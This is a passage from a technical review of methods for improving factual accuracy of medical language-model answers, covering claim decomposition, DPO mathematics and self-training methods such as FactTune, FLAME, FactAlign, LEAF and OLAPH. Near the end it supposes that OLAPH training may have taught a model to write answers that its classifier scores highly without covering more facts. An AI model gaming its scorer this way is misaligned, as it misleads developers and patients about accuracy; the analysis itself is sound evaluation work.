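Splitting an answer into small claims is useful because a single sentence often contains both true and false facts. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A checker that gives one verdict per sentence must either reject the true facts in a mixed sentence or accept the false ones, and in practice it may accept the false ones. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) analyzes misclassified claims and describes a recurring error in which a statement with several parts was accepted because the evidence supported some of them.

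The argument for checking larger claims is that some facts depend on how the parts of a sentence are connected, and splitting the sentence can lose that connection. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. The separate pieces may all be true even if the impeachment set no such precedent. A medical example is "this drug is unsafe for you because you have asthma". The drug may be unsafe for the patient, and the patient may have asthma, but the asthma may not be why the drug is unsafe.

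Splitting an answer into very small claims can also distort the count, because one fact may be counted several times. For example, SAFE extracted several overlapping claims from a text about Napoleon's last home: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Human raters preferred VeriScore's larger claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. However, the comparison favored VeriScore, because raters had to pick the list with the fewest unverifiable claims, which VeriScore was designed to produce.

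*The Warrant Gap* (2026) compared splitting claims with asking a model to check each claim whole. Splitting into atomic claims lowered accuracy by up to 7.4 points, while forcing every claim into six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) lowered it by up to 27.6. A splitting method that adapts to the text thus does much less harm than a rigid one.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core fact together with its conditions, shows the checker the whole claim, and then scores each part separately. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for a method that used only small claims. The improvement is modest, and the human scores came from counting atomic facts, which favours methods that count small units.

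Partial credit is also questionable for doses. If a model wrongly wrote "severe kidney disease" instead of "normal kidney function", TriQua could mark the dose and the word "adults" as supported and only the kidney condition as wrong, giving the sentence a score of 67%. A checker should fail the whole sentence, because a patient with severe kidney disease could be given the wrong dose.

MedSNIP is the most direct test of claim size in medicine. Iqbal and colleagues started with 276 answers to consumer-health questions and clinical cases, which physicians had already divided into 5,755 claims and labelled as true or false. Six annotators with a background in biomedical language processing grouped these claims into 2,524 snippets, each containing the clauses a reader needs to judge one point. For instance, a lab value would go with its normal range, and a recommendation with its condition.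 They kept independent facts separate, partly so that a false claim wouldn't be missed among true ones. Of the snippets, 970 contain just one claim.

Six models then judged the single claims and the snippets without searching for evidence. The table gives their F1 scores for false statements. F1 combines the share of a model's "false" verdicts that were right with the share of false statements it found, and a perfect score is 1.

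| Checker | Single claims | Snippets grouped by people | Snippets grouped by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 |

All the figures in the table are low, but every checker did better with the snippets that people had grouped. The gains were statistically significant only for the first four checkers. With automatic grouping, four of the six did worse than with single claims. Larger units seem to need a checker that can reason about several clauses at once.

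The detailed results fit the kidney example fairly well. Among passages where grouping joined several claims, causal and conditional passages gained the most, at 0.083. Passages with a single claim gained almost as much, which grouping can't explain, so the researchers also tested claims they had reworded but not grouped. Clearer wording accounted for 94% of the gain on single-claim passages but only 25% of the gain on causal and conditional ones.

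Part of the remaining gain may be arithmetic, however. One false claim will usually make a whole snippet false, so false snippets should be more common than false claims, and F1 for detecting false statements tends to rise when they are more common. A checker that finds 40% of false statements and wrongly flags 10% of true ones would have an F1 of 0.39 if 13.6% of the statements were false, the actual rate for MedSNIP's snippets, but 0.29 if only 7% were false. That difference is about as large as GPT-5.4's gain.

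The test of automatic grouping has another weakness. The researchers took the snippets' labels from the original claims and apparently dropped snippets that mixed true and false claims, where small claims should have the greatest advantage.

Two other medical datasets, MedHallu and HealthFC, avoid the arithmetic problem because the checker gives one verdict per item, however finely the item is split. With the same automatic grouping, GPT-5.4 gained 0.026 on MedHallu and nothing on HealthFC, but most of these items are a single sentence and have little context to lose. Overall, the evidence favours keeping conditions and reasons attached to the claims that depend on them. It doesn't show that bigger claims are better in general.

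Claim size also affects the cost of training on these scores. The MedSNIP answers contain about 21 claims each. At that rate, checking six sampled answers to each of MedLFQA's 4,948 questions would require about 620,000 judgments, while comparing the answers with prepared statements would require about 147,000. Grouping claims into snippets by hand reduces the number of units to 9 per answer, but grouping them automatically adds a cost. Iqbal and colleagues found that checking snippets cost 19% more overall than checking single claims when GPT-5.4 did the splitting, but 34% less with the much cheaper GPT-OSS 20B.

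## Learning from pairs of sampled answers

As in the missed-dose example, a model's sampled answers to the same question differ in accuracy, so training can favour the more accurate ones without teaching the model anything new.

### Facts that appear in only some samples

How much this can achieve depends on how often a model's samples contain a fact that its usual answer misses. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) estimated this frequency for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, using short factual questions with one right answer. They wrote ten prompts for each question, and for each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5.

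The model's most likely answer was right with every prompt for 24% of the questions and with only some prompts for 23%. For another 17%, the most likely answer was always wrong, but at least one of the 160 samples was right. For example, the model's most likely answers about Scott McGrew's occupation included "film director" and "actor", but its samples included the correct answer, "journalist". For the remaining 36%, the right answer never appeared.

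Training on ranked samples can improve the model most on the middle 40% of questions, where the right answer turns up some of the time. It can't help with the last 36%, where no sampled answer is right. The number of samples also matters, because a right answer that turns up once in 160 samples has only about a 4% chance of appearing in a set of six.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

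There is good evidence that training a model to imitate answers containing facts it lacks can make it hallucinate more. The obvious alternative to training on the model's own sampled answers is to have it imitate better answers from doctors or from a system that can search for evidence, and these would contain such facts.

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, meaning facts that had never appeared in the model's samples. The model learned these much more slowly than the others. They did little harm if the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, mainly because the model had learned few of them, but the harm was large if training continued until the model had memorised the whole set. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of new questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8%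 at the end. Its accuracy on questions it had originally got right with every prompt fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained on facts it already got right some of the time barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.2%.

A simple formula fitted the results well, accounting for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ size of training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ size of training set)

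Learning an unknown fact thus did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. The harm also spread to unrelated kinds of question, which suggests that the model had learned more generally to give answers with no basis in its existing knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later found evidence of a related effect: after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the names in them, even in irrelevant contexts.

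Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on one-line answers and left DPO and long texts to future work. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) covered both in a small experiment in *FLAME*. They trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies, using either its own text or text it had written with the help of a search system. The search-assisted biographies were more accurate, with a FActScore of 55.4% against 39.1% for the model alone.

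| Training | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Imitating its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Imitating search-assisted biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO, preferring its own higher-scoring biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO, preferring search-assisted biographies to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

In the last row, the preferred biographies were more accurate than the rejected ones, yet after training the model made far more false claims than before. Unfamiliar facts may not fully explain this. The preferred text always came from the search system, so training rewarded anything typical of such text, perhaps including a high density of names and dates. The model may have learned to write with the same density but without the documents, since its biographies grew from 36 claims to 48. Whatever the cause, pairs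 of the model's own answers worked better.

The doctors' answers in K-QA could cause the same problem. They are probably more accurate than a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, but a model that imitates them could learn to state precise doses whether or not it can recall them correctly.

Another way to use unknown facts is to train the model to say "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with that phrase, accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% even after long training. But the model answered fewer than 60% of the questions.

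### How DPO turns rankings into training

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO for answers that people had ranked, but the method works the same way when a program ranks them. Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model on the rankings, then had the language model generate new answers throughout training and adjust to their rewards. DPO trains the language model using only a fixed set of ranked pairs and one formula.

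The derivation starts from the training goal introduced earlier, reward minus a penalty for drift, averaged over the model's own answers:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log [π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)]

The best possible model for this goal, πᵣ, has a simple form:

πᵣ(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

It multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

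To see why no model can do better, use this formula to rewrite the goal as

β × log *Z*(*x*) − β × log [π(*y* | *x*) ÷ πᵣ(*y* | *x*)]

The first term is the same for every model. The second logarithm, averaged over the model's own answers, is never negative and is zero only when π and πᵣ are identical, so the total is highest when π equals πᵣ.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, a good one with probability 0.2 and reward 1, and a bad one with probability 0.8 and reward 0. The best model gives the good answer 40% of the time with β at 1, and 65% of the time with β at 0.5. An answer that starts with zero probability would stay at zero whatever its reward.

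Nobody can calculate *Z*(*x*) for a real model, because it covers every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by rearranging the formula to give the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β × log [πᵣ(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β × log *Z*(*x*)

They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options. Under this model, the probability that answer *y*⁺ beats answer *y*⁻ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

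σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Both answers are to the same question, so the term with *Z*(*x*) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The last step is to replace πᵣ with π, the model in training, and adjust π so that the recorded rankings become as probable as possible. This means minimising the DPO loss:

*L* = − average of log σ(β × log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β × log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

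The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the question, *y*⁺ the better answer and *y*⁻ the worse one.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The starting model stays fixed.
- β is the price of drift.
- σ is the function defined above, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
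- log is the natural logarithm, and the average is over all the pairs.

At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose β is 0.01 and training raises the log-ratio of the better answer by 20 and lowers that of the worse answer by 30. The margin, which is the quantity inside σ, becomes 0.01 × (20 + 30) = 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.622, so the loss falls to 0.474.

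A rise of 20 in the log-ratio makes the better answer about 485 million times as likely as before. The log-ratio adds up over all the tokens in an answer, so an answer of 100 tokens needs an average rise of only 0.2 per token, which makes each token about 22% more likely.

The size of each pair's effect on the model is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.378 after the change in the example. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore have less effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

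The loss in this formula depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. It would also be 0.474 if the better answer's log-ratio had fallen by 10 and the worse one's by 60. DPO can thus make both answers less likely, and the lost probability goes to other answers, which the judge may never have scored. The loss also doesn't depend on how far apart the judge's scores were. A pair with scores of 90 and 30 counts as much as one with scores of 61 and 60, even though a single error by the judge could have reversed the ranking of the second pair.

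### FactTune

Researchers were using DPO to reduce medical errors by late 2023. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained models called FactTune on automatically ranked answers. They chose 200 common medical conditions with Wikipedia pages, 150 for training and 50 for testing. GPT-3.5 wrote six questions about each condition, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?", and Llama-1 7B wrote six short answers to each question at temperature 1.

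The six answers to each question make 15 pairs. The researchers used every pair with unequal scores, so the 900 training questions provided up to 13,500 pairs without human raters. They first fine-tuned the model on all the sampled answers, good and bad, and then applied DPO to the pairs. Llama-1 supplied the answers even for training Llama-2, so Llama-2 learned from the samples of a closely related model instead of its own.

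They compared two ways of scoring the answers. The first is FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and a small Llama model checks them against Wikipedia.

The second method needs no reference text. It relies on the fact that language models tend to be more consistent when they are right. GPT-3.5 turns each claim in the long answer into a question. For example, a claim that estrogen declines during menopause becomes "During menopause there is a decline in what?" Llama-1 answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that match. If the largest group has 14 answers, the claim scores 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7. The long answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

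Consistency is an easy substitute for evidence, but it can give false claims high scores. A misconception that the model repeats 20 times out of 20 gets a perfect score. The method also uses the size of the largest group of answers, even if that group disagrees with the original claim. A claim that named the wrong hormone would still score 0.7 if 14 of the 20 new answers said estrogen. Some medical claims became yes-or-no questions, such as whether the signs of breast cancer include a lump, and a model that usually answers yes would get high scores on all of them.

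The table shows the medical results.

| Starting model | Training | Correct claims per answer | Errors per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Fine-tuning only | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | FactTune, consistency | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | FactTune, Wikipedia | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | No further training | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | FactTune, consistency | 10.34 | 5.69 | 64.5% |
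| Llama-2 7B Chat | FactTune, Wikipedia | 9.38 | 5.25 | 68.2% |

Training the basic Llama-2 on the Wikipedia scores cut errors nearly in half. The number of correct claims rose slightly, so the percentage of correct claims didn't improve just because the model made fewer claims. The fine-tuned baseline was also trained on sampled answers, which suggests that the gain came from the rankings. The test used the same kind of score as the training, but human raters also found an improvement in a similar model.

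The gains were much smaller for the chat version of Llama-2, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. The share of correct claims rose by less than five points, to a reported 68.2%. Even this gain may be overstated, because 9.38 correct claims and 5.25 errors give a share of 64.1%. The gain may have been smaller because the chat model's own answers were less like the Llama-1 answers in the training pairs.

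In a revised version of *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) used 295 medical conditions, 100 of them for testing, and found the same pattern. For the basic Llama-2, the share of correct claims rose from 62.7% to 80.9%, and errors per answer fell from 6.22 to 2.97. For the chat model, the share rose from 61.9% to 66.7%, and errors fell only from 6.69 to 6.21. Training the chat model on biographies instead left its medical errors almost unchanged, at 6.66. Training also made answers less fluent, with GPT-4 judging those from the Wikipedia-trained model more fluent than the baseline's only 33% of the time.

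Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so these percentages are out of date. The chat results probably better indicate how the method would perform today, because the models that patients use have already been trained extensively on preferences.

### FLAME and FactAlign

Tian and colleagues trained only for accuracy, which can make a model less helpful. Lin and colleagues observed this with Llama-2 70B. Training on accuracy pairs alone gave it a FActScore of 47.1% on biographies, compared with 42.3% for ordinary preference training. But on general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the accuracy-trained model's responses to the ordinary model's only 40.8% of the time.

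FLAME treats factual requests separately. The model first classifies each instruction as one that calls for facts, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", or one that does not, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual requests, the model is fine-tuned on its own sampled answers, which avoids teaching it unfamiliar facts. For all other requests, it is fine-tuned on answers written by people. DPO then uses helpfulness pairs for all instructions and adds accuracy pairs for the factual ones, leaving out any accuracy pair whose two answers differ greatly in helpfulness.

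With FLAME, the model's FActScore was 47.9%, and the judge preferred its responses 51.2% of the time. False claims per biography fell from 35.0 to 28.5. The original Llama-2 70B, given a few example biographies in its prompt and no further training, had scored 53.1%, though its biographies were shorter. FLAME therefore recovered only about half of the accuracy lost in ordinary training.

*FactAlign* replaces DPO with a related method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a yes-or-no label for each answer rather than a pair of answers. An answer gets a "yes" if its F1@100, which combines precision and the number of supported claims, is above 0.75. Each sentence also gets a label, which is "yes" only if the evidence supports every claim in it. This is useful because a false claim in one sentence doesn't count against the true sentences around it, whereas a DPO pair makes the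 whole of the worse answer less likely. In a test with one round of training, leaving out the sentence labels lowered F1@100 from 77.1 to 73.1.

Over three rounds with fresh samples, FactAlign raised the score of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 61.7 to 86.5. Most of this gain came from longer answers. The number of claims per answer roughly doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, but a patient would still have seen an average of about 28 false or unsupported claims per answer, up from about 15. Llama-3 8B did better, with unsupported claims falling from about 34 to 29 per answer.

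These gains have been hard to repeat. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained FLAME at its original size. Its FActScore of 54.2% was higher than Lin and colleagues had reported, but the judge preferred its responses only 37.7% of the time, so the loss of helpfulness had returned. The released FactAlign model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model, but a version retrained without the general-purpose data in the original recipe scored 2.6 points below its baseline. FactAlign's developers had also found that the method failed without this data, because the model overfitted and often repeated itself.

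Amatya and colleagues then applied FLAME and FactAlign to Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training. On biographies, 35.1% of the original model's claims were supported, compared with 33.8% after FLAME and 34.3% after FactAlign. Neither difference was statistically significant. The team adjusted only a small set of added parameters, used less training than the original papers and trained each model once, so a full-scale attempt might do better. They didn't retrain FactTune, but the lack of improvement is consistent with FactTune's small gains on the chat model.

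### LEAF

In *LEAF*, Tran, Wang and colleagues (2025) used similar self-training for medical questions, with a fact-checker that searches medical sources. The model answers each question five times, and the checker scores each answer by the share of its sentences that the sources support. In one version, the model imitates only answers whose sentences are all supported. In the other, it learns from pairs of highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, using SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version.

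On five sets of medical exam and research questions, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.7% accuracy before training and about 67.5% after either version of the training. Choosing the answer the checker scored highest out of five from the untrained model gave 68.0%, and choosing the lowest gave 60.1%, so the checker could tell better answers from worse ones to a useful extent. After training, a single answer was nearly as accurate as the checker's top choice of five had been. Because these questions have fixed answers, the results don't measure how many false claims the model would make in a long reply to a patient.

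Tran and colleagues also reported an 83% improvement in factuality scores using LEAF on a healthcare organisation's private documents. If this is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 30% to 55% or from 50% to 91.5%, which would leave very different numbers of errors. LEAF also includes a method that looks up evidence and rewrites faulty answers without any training, so the figure isn't clear evidence for self-training.

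## Repeated rounds of sampling, scoring and training: the OLAPH method

OLAPH ranks a model's answers by how closely they match a reference answer and a list of statements taken from it, whereas FactTune and LEAF check the claims in the answers. OLAPH also runs for several rounds, with the model trained in each round writing the answers for the next round. Jeong and colleagues reported large gains on their own scores, many of them after a single round.

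### The training loop

The instructions that Jeong and colleagues published with their code give the order of work:

1. The untrained model writes six answers to every training question, one at temperature 0 (deterministic decoding) and five at temperature 1.
2. A program gives each answer a composite score, which combines seven measures.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate its own highest-scoring answers.
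4. The fine-tuned model writes six new answers to every question, and the program scores them.
5. The program splits the answers at a score of 200 and makes preference pairs, with an answer above the threshold as the better one and an answer below it as the worse one.
6. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
7. The updated model goes back to step 4. The instructions list three rounds of DPO in all.

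The model never imitates text written by a doctor or GPT-4, which avoids the problem that Gekhman and colleagues found with training on unfamiliar facts. Jeong and colleagues present this as a way to avoid expensive human annotation, but the scoring still needs a reference answer and a list of statements for every training question.

The first DPO round is mainly meant to stop the model from writing nonsense and repeating itself. For this round, the researchers set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, to 5 × 10⁻⁷. In later rounds, the model has to learn to distinguish between answers that are all reasonably well formed, so the researchers lowered the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁷. They kept β, which controls the penalty for drifting from the reference model, at 0.01.

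It is not entirely clear which model the drift is measured from. In the paper's formula, the fixed comparison model is the fine-tuned model from step 3. But according to the code's instructions, users should change the starting model in the settings file for each new round. If the comparison model changes with it, DPO restrains the drift within each round but not the total drift over three rounds.

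### The composite score

The composite score adds up three groups of measures, each with its own weight:

score = α₁ × (ROUGE-1 + ROUGE-2 + ROUGE-L) + α₂ × (BLEURT + BERTScore) + α₃ × (comprehensiveness − hallucination)

- The ROUGE measures count words that the answer shares with the reference answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Together they can contribute up to 300 points.
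- BLEURT and BERTScore estimate how similar the two texts are in meaning. BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model gives to their words, and BLEURT is a model that learned to predict human ratings. Together they can contribute up to 200 points.
- The last group is the factuality score described earlier, which runs from −100 to 100.

In the main experiments all three weights were 1.

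Only the factuality group depends on whether an answer makes particular medical points. "Take an extra dose" and "Do not take an extra dose" share most of their words, so ROUGE would give them almost the same score. BERTScore varies little between good and bad answers. Across five models and five test sets, before and after training, its averages were all between about 76 and 86. Untrained BioMistral had a BERTScore of 77.7 on a test set where its factuality score was −74.2.

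The three groups have equal weights but unequal influence on the composite score, because factuality varies far more than the other two. After BioMistral was fine-tuned, the standard deviation was 62.5 for factuality, 6.8 for word overlap and 5.1 for semantic similarity. If a question's six answers vary in similar proportions, and the three groups vary independently, factuality accounts for about 98% of the variance in the composite score. The early rounds would then mostly reward factuality, as the researchers' judge measures it.

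The researchers chose the threshold of 200 after reading answers and noticing that the ones they liked generally scored above it. They later tried thresholds of 0, 50, 100 and 150, which gave BioMistral factuality scores of 80.8, 85.7, 81.3 and 84.5 after two rounds, compared with 86.5 for a threshold of 200. The scores show no clear pattern, so the exact threshold probably matters little.

### From six scores to preference pairs

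The question about a missed dose of Saxenda has five must-have statements and one nice-to-have statement. The table shows invented scores for six answers to it, assuming a judge that labels every statement correctly. Answer A comes from deterministic decoding.

| Answer | Must-haves covered | Statements contradicted | Factuality | Word overlap | Semantic similarity | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
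| A | 3 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 60.0 | 45 | 115 | 220.0 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 100.0 | 50 | 120 | 270.0 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 1 of 6 | 23.3 | 38 | 112 | 173.3 |
| D | 4 of 5 | 1 of 6 | 63.3 | 30 | 110 | 203.3 |
| E | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 | −13.3 | 25 | 108 | 119.7 |
| F | 3 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 60.0 | 22 | 109 | 191.0 |

If these were the answers in step 2, the model would learn to imitate B. In a DPO round, A, B and D are above the threshold and C, E and F are below it. Pairing every high answer with every low one gives nine pairs, with A, B and D each preferred over C, E and F.

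Most of these pairs are sensible training examples, but D over F may not be. Suppose D covers four of the must-have statements and then tells the patient to take an extra dose to catch up, while F omits two must-have statements but says nothing wrong. D still scores 12.3 points higher, because covering one more statement adds 20 points, the contradiction subtracts only 16.7, and D's wording is closer to the reference. DPO would then make the dangerous answer more likely relative to the harmless one. This pair would also count as much as B over E, where the gap is 150 points.

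A and B don't form a pair, even though B is 50 points better, because both are above 200. If all six answers had scored above 200, the question would have produced no pairs. Jeong and colleagues list 8,731 pairs for BioMistral's first DPO round, or about 1.8 per training question. Either many questions had all or nearly all of their answers on one side of the threshold, or the program didn't use every combination.

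### Results after one round

MedLFQA's five sets have no separate training questions, so the researchers tested on one set at a time and trained on the other four. They did this for five models with about 7 billion parameters each. LLaMA2 and Mistral are general models, and the names in the code show that the researchers used the base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Meditron and BioMistral had extra training on medical text. Self-BioRAG, from the same research group as OLAPH, had already been trained on varied instructions, including questions with long answers.

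The table gives factuality scores before and after one round.

| Test set | LLaMA2 | Mistral | Meditron | Self-BioRAG | BioMistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveQA | 16.1 → 42.3 | 19.1 → 33.6 | −1.0 → 33.3 | 28.3 → 46.6 | −45.3 → 38.1 |
| MedicationQA | −2.4 → 14.1 | 13.1 → 35.0 | −12.0 → 25.3 | 14.6 → 26.9 | −74.2 → 41.8 |
| HealthSearchQA | 24.8 → 36.4 | 57.4 → 67.6 | −8.7 → 0.7 | 34.0 → 46.6 | −17.8 → 53.7 |
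| K-QA Golden | 0.8 → 28.5 | 15.8 → 50.4 | −10.8 → 42.6 | 33.3 → 42.3 | −26.0 → 51.1 |
| K-QA Silver | −18.6 → −5.2 | −14.4 → 54.9 | −25.4 → 19.1 | 10.1 → 24.7 | −45.1 → 19.5 |

Factuality rose in all 25 cases. On K-QA Golden, where doctors wrote the reference answers, BioMistral rose from −26.0 to 51.1, close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 52.5. GPT-4o scored 85.9 on the same questions and Claude 3 Sonnet 82.8. The scores after training come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary table implies 38.2 instead of 28.5 for LLaMA2 on K-QA Golden.

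The other two groups of measures rose less consistently. BioMistral's average ROUGE score on K-QA Golden more than doubled, from 7.5 to 17.3, but Self-BioRAG's rose by less than a point. Mistral's ROUGE score fell by 1.9 on both LiveQA and HealthSearchQA, and its semantic similarity fell slightly on three of the five sets. These drops aren't necessarily bad, because a model can make more of the needed points in its own words. On LiveQA, Mistral's factuality rose by 14.5 while its answers became less like the reference answers.

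The models that started lowest tended to gain most. BioMistral had the worst average score before training and gained 83 points on average, while Self-BioRAG had the best and gained 13. Much of BioMistral's gain may come from learning to answer questions at all. In one example in the paper, the untrained model responds to a question about an antidepressant with a rambling story about someone's father. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned BioMistral on answers chosen only for word overlap and semantic similarity, it still scored 33.5 for factuality on K-QA Golden, about 60 points above the untrained model.

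A fairer baseline would be a model that had learned the task from unranked answers, like the one Tian and colleagues used for FactTune. BioMistral's gain from OLAPH's ranking would probably be much smaller against that baseline. Self-BioRAG's gains of 9 to 18 points may better indicate how much one round improves a model that can already do the task.

All five models date from 2023 or early 2024 and are far weaker than the ones patients use now. Jeong and colleagues added code for Gemma 7B and two versions of Llama 3 8B in May 2024, but these are also small and old.

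### Later rounds

The researchers also followed each model through several rounds on K-QA Golden, and most of the improvement came early. BioMistral's factuality score rose from 38.2 after fine-tuning to 81.2 after one round of DPO and 86.5 after two. Self-BioRAG's rose from 73.1 to 92.3 and then 94.5. The maximum score is 100, so Self-BioRAG's gains levelled off partly because it had little room left to improve.

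BioMistral's word overlap with the reference answers kept rising after its factuality had nearly stopped rising. The sum of its three ROUGE scores rose from 24.2 to 36.9 in the first DPO round and to 55.7 in the second.

Jeong and colleagues used the scores of GPT-4's answers as an upper bound and found that BioMistral reached it after the last round of DPO. But this comparison relies on the small entailment classifier, and the scores look too high. A factuality score of 86.5 means that the answers covered at least 86.5% of the must-have statements, since subtracting the hallucination score can only lower it. On the same questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, Manes and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers covered only 67.7%. It is hard to believe that a 7-billion-parameter model covered that much more than GPT-4. More likely, the classifier counts statements as covered when GPT-4 would not,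 or the training taught BioMistral to write answers that the classifier scores highly.

The standard deviation of BioMistral's factuality score also fell, from 62.5 after fine-tuning to 15.5 after one round of DPO and 7.9 after two. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had become more confident and its answers more reliable. A patient usually sees only one answer, so less variation is good as long as the model's usual answer is right, because a model can also repeat the same mistake consistently.

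Less variation also gives the model less to learn from in the next round. *AIPO* (2024), a study of repeated DPO on general instructions, reports a similarity of 0.86 between the two answers in a pair when the model wrote both, compared with 0.64 for pairs from an outside collection. In those experiments, repeated training on a model's own answers made its responses markedly longer. The researchers suspect that the high similarity caused this and also made the responses less informative.

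OLAPH may be partly protected against this, because its ROUGE scores compare each answer with a reference of about a hundred words, and the usual version of ROUGE penalises words that the reference doesn't contain. But the factuality score does not penalise length, and a longer answer has more chances to cover a must-have statement.

OLAPH continues training from the latest model in each round, whereas the method in *ReMedi* (2026), which predicts clinical outcomes, restarts fine-tuning and DPO from the original base model. It uses the latest model only to generate training examples for the next round. Restarting is meant to limit overfitting. It should also prevent small distortions in the model from building up over the rounds, although they can still pass through the examples.

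### Removing factuality from the score

To measure how much the factuality group contributes, the researchers varied its weight from 0 to 1 and kept the other two at 1. They trained BioMistral on the other four sets and tested it on K-QA Golden. The last column gives the sum of the three ROUGE scores.

| Weight of factuality | Factuality after fine-tuning | Factuality after one DPO round | Factuality after two DPO rounds | Word overlap after two DPO rounds |
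|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 51.2 |
| 0.2 | 36.8 | 51.2 | 54.1 | 52.3 |
| 0.4 | 35.8 | 59.2 | 62.1 | 52.1 |
| 0.6 | 37.2 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 52.3 |
| 0.8 | 36.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 52.4 |
| 1 | 38.2 | 81.2 | 86.5 | 55.7 |

With the weight at 0, factuality stayed near 33 through both rounds, although word overlap rose from 22.3 after fine-tuning to 51.2. The model's wording became more like that of the reference answers, but it did not make more of their essential points. Self-BioRAG showed the same pattern, with factuality of 63.2 after fine-tuning and 62.3 after two rounds of DPO.

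This is useful evidence against ranking medical answers by resemblance alone. In this experiment, ROUGE and BERTScore were poor stand-ins for accuracy. A model could score considerably higher on them without covering more of the must-have statements, even though most of those statements came from texts much like the ones it was learning to resemble. Developers may be tempted to use these metrics because they take little compute and don't need a list of statements.

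The researchers never set the weights of the other two groups to 0, so the experiment doesn't show that those groups are useless. The groups may keep answers readable, or stop the model from writing a bare list of points that scores well with the classifier. Word overlap was highest with the factuality weight at 1, so the two goals did not conflict here.

The researchers don't give the threshold they used in these runs. Without the factuality group, BioMistral's average composite score after fine-tuning was only about 133, so few answers could have reached 200, and DPO would have had almost no pairs to learn from. Since word overlap rose so much, the researchers presumably lowered the threshold. If the number of pairs differed between weights, that might explain some of the differences in the table.

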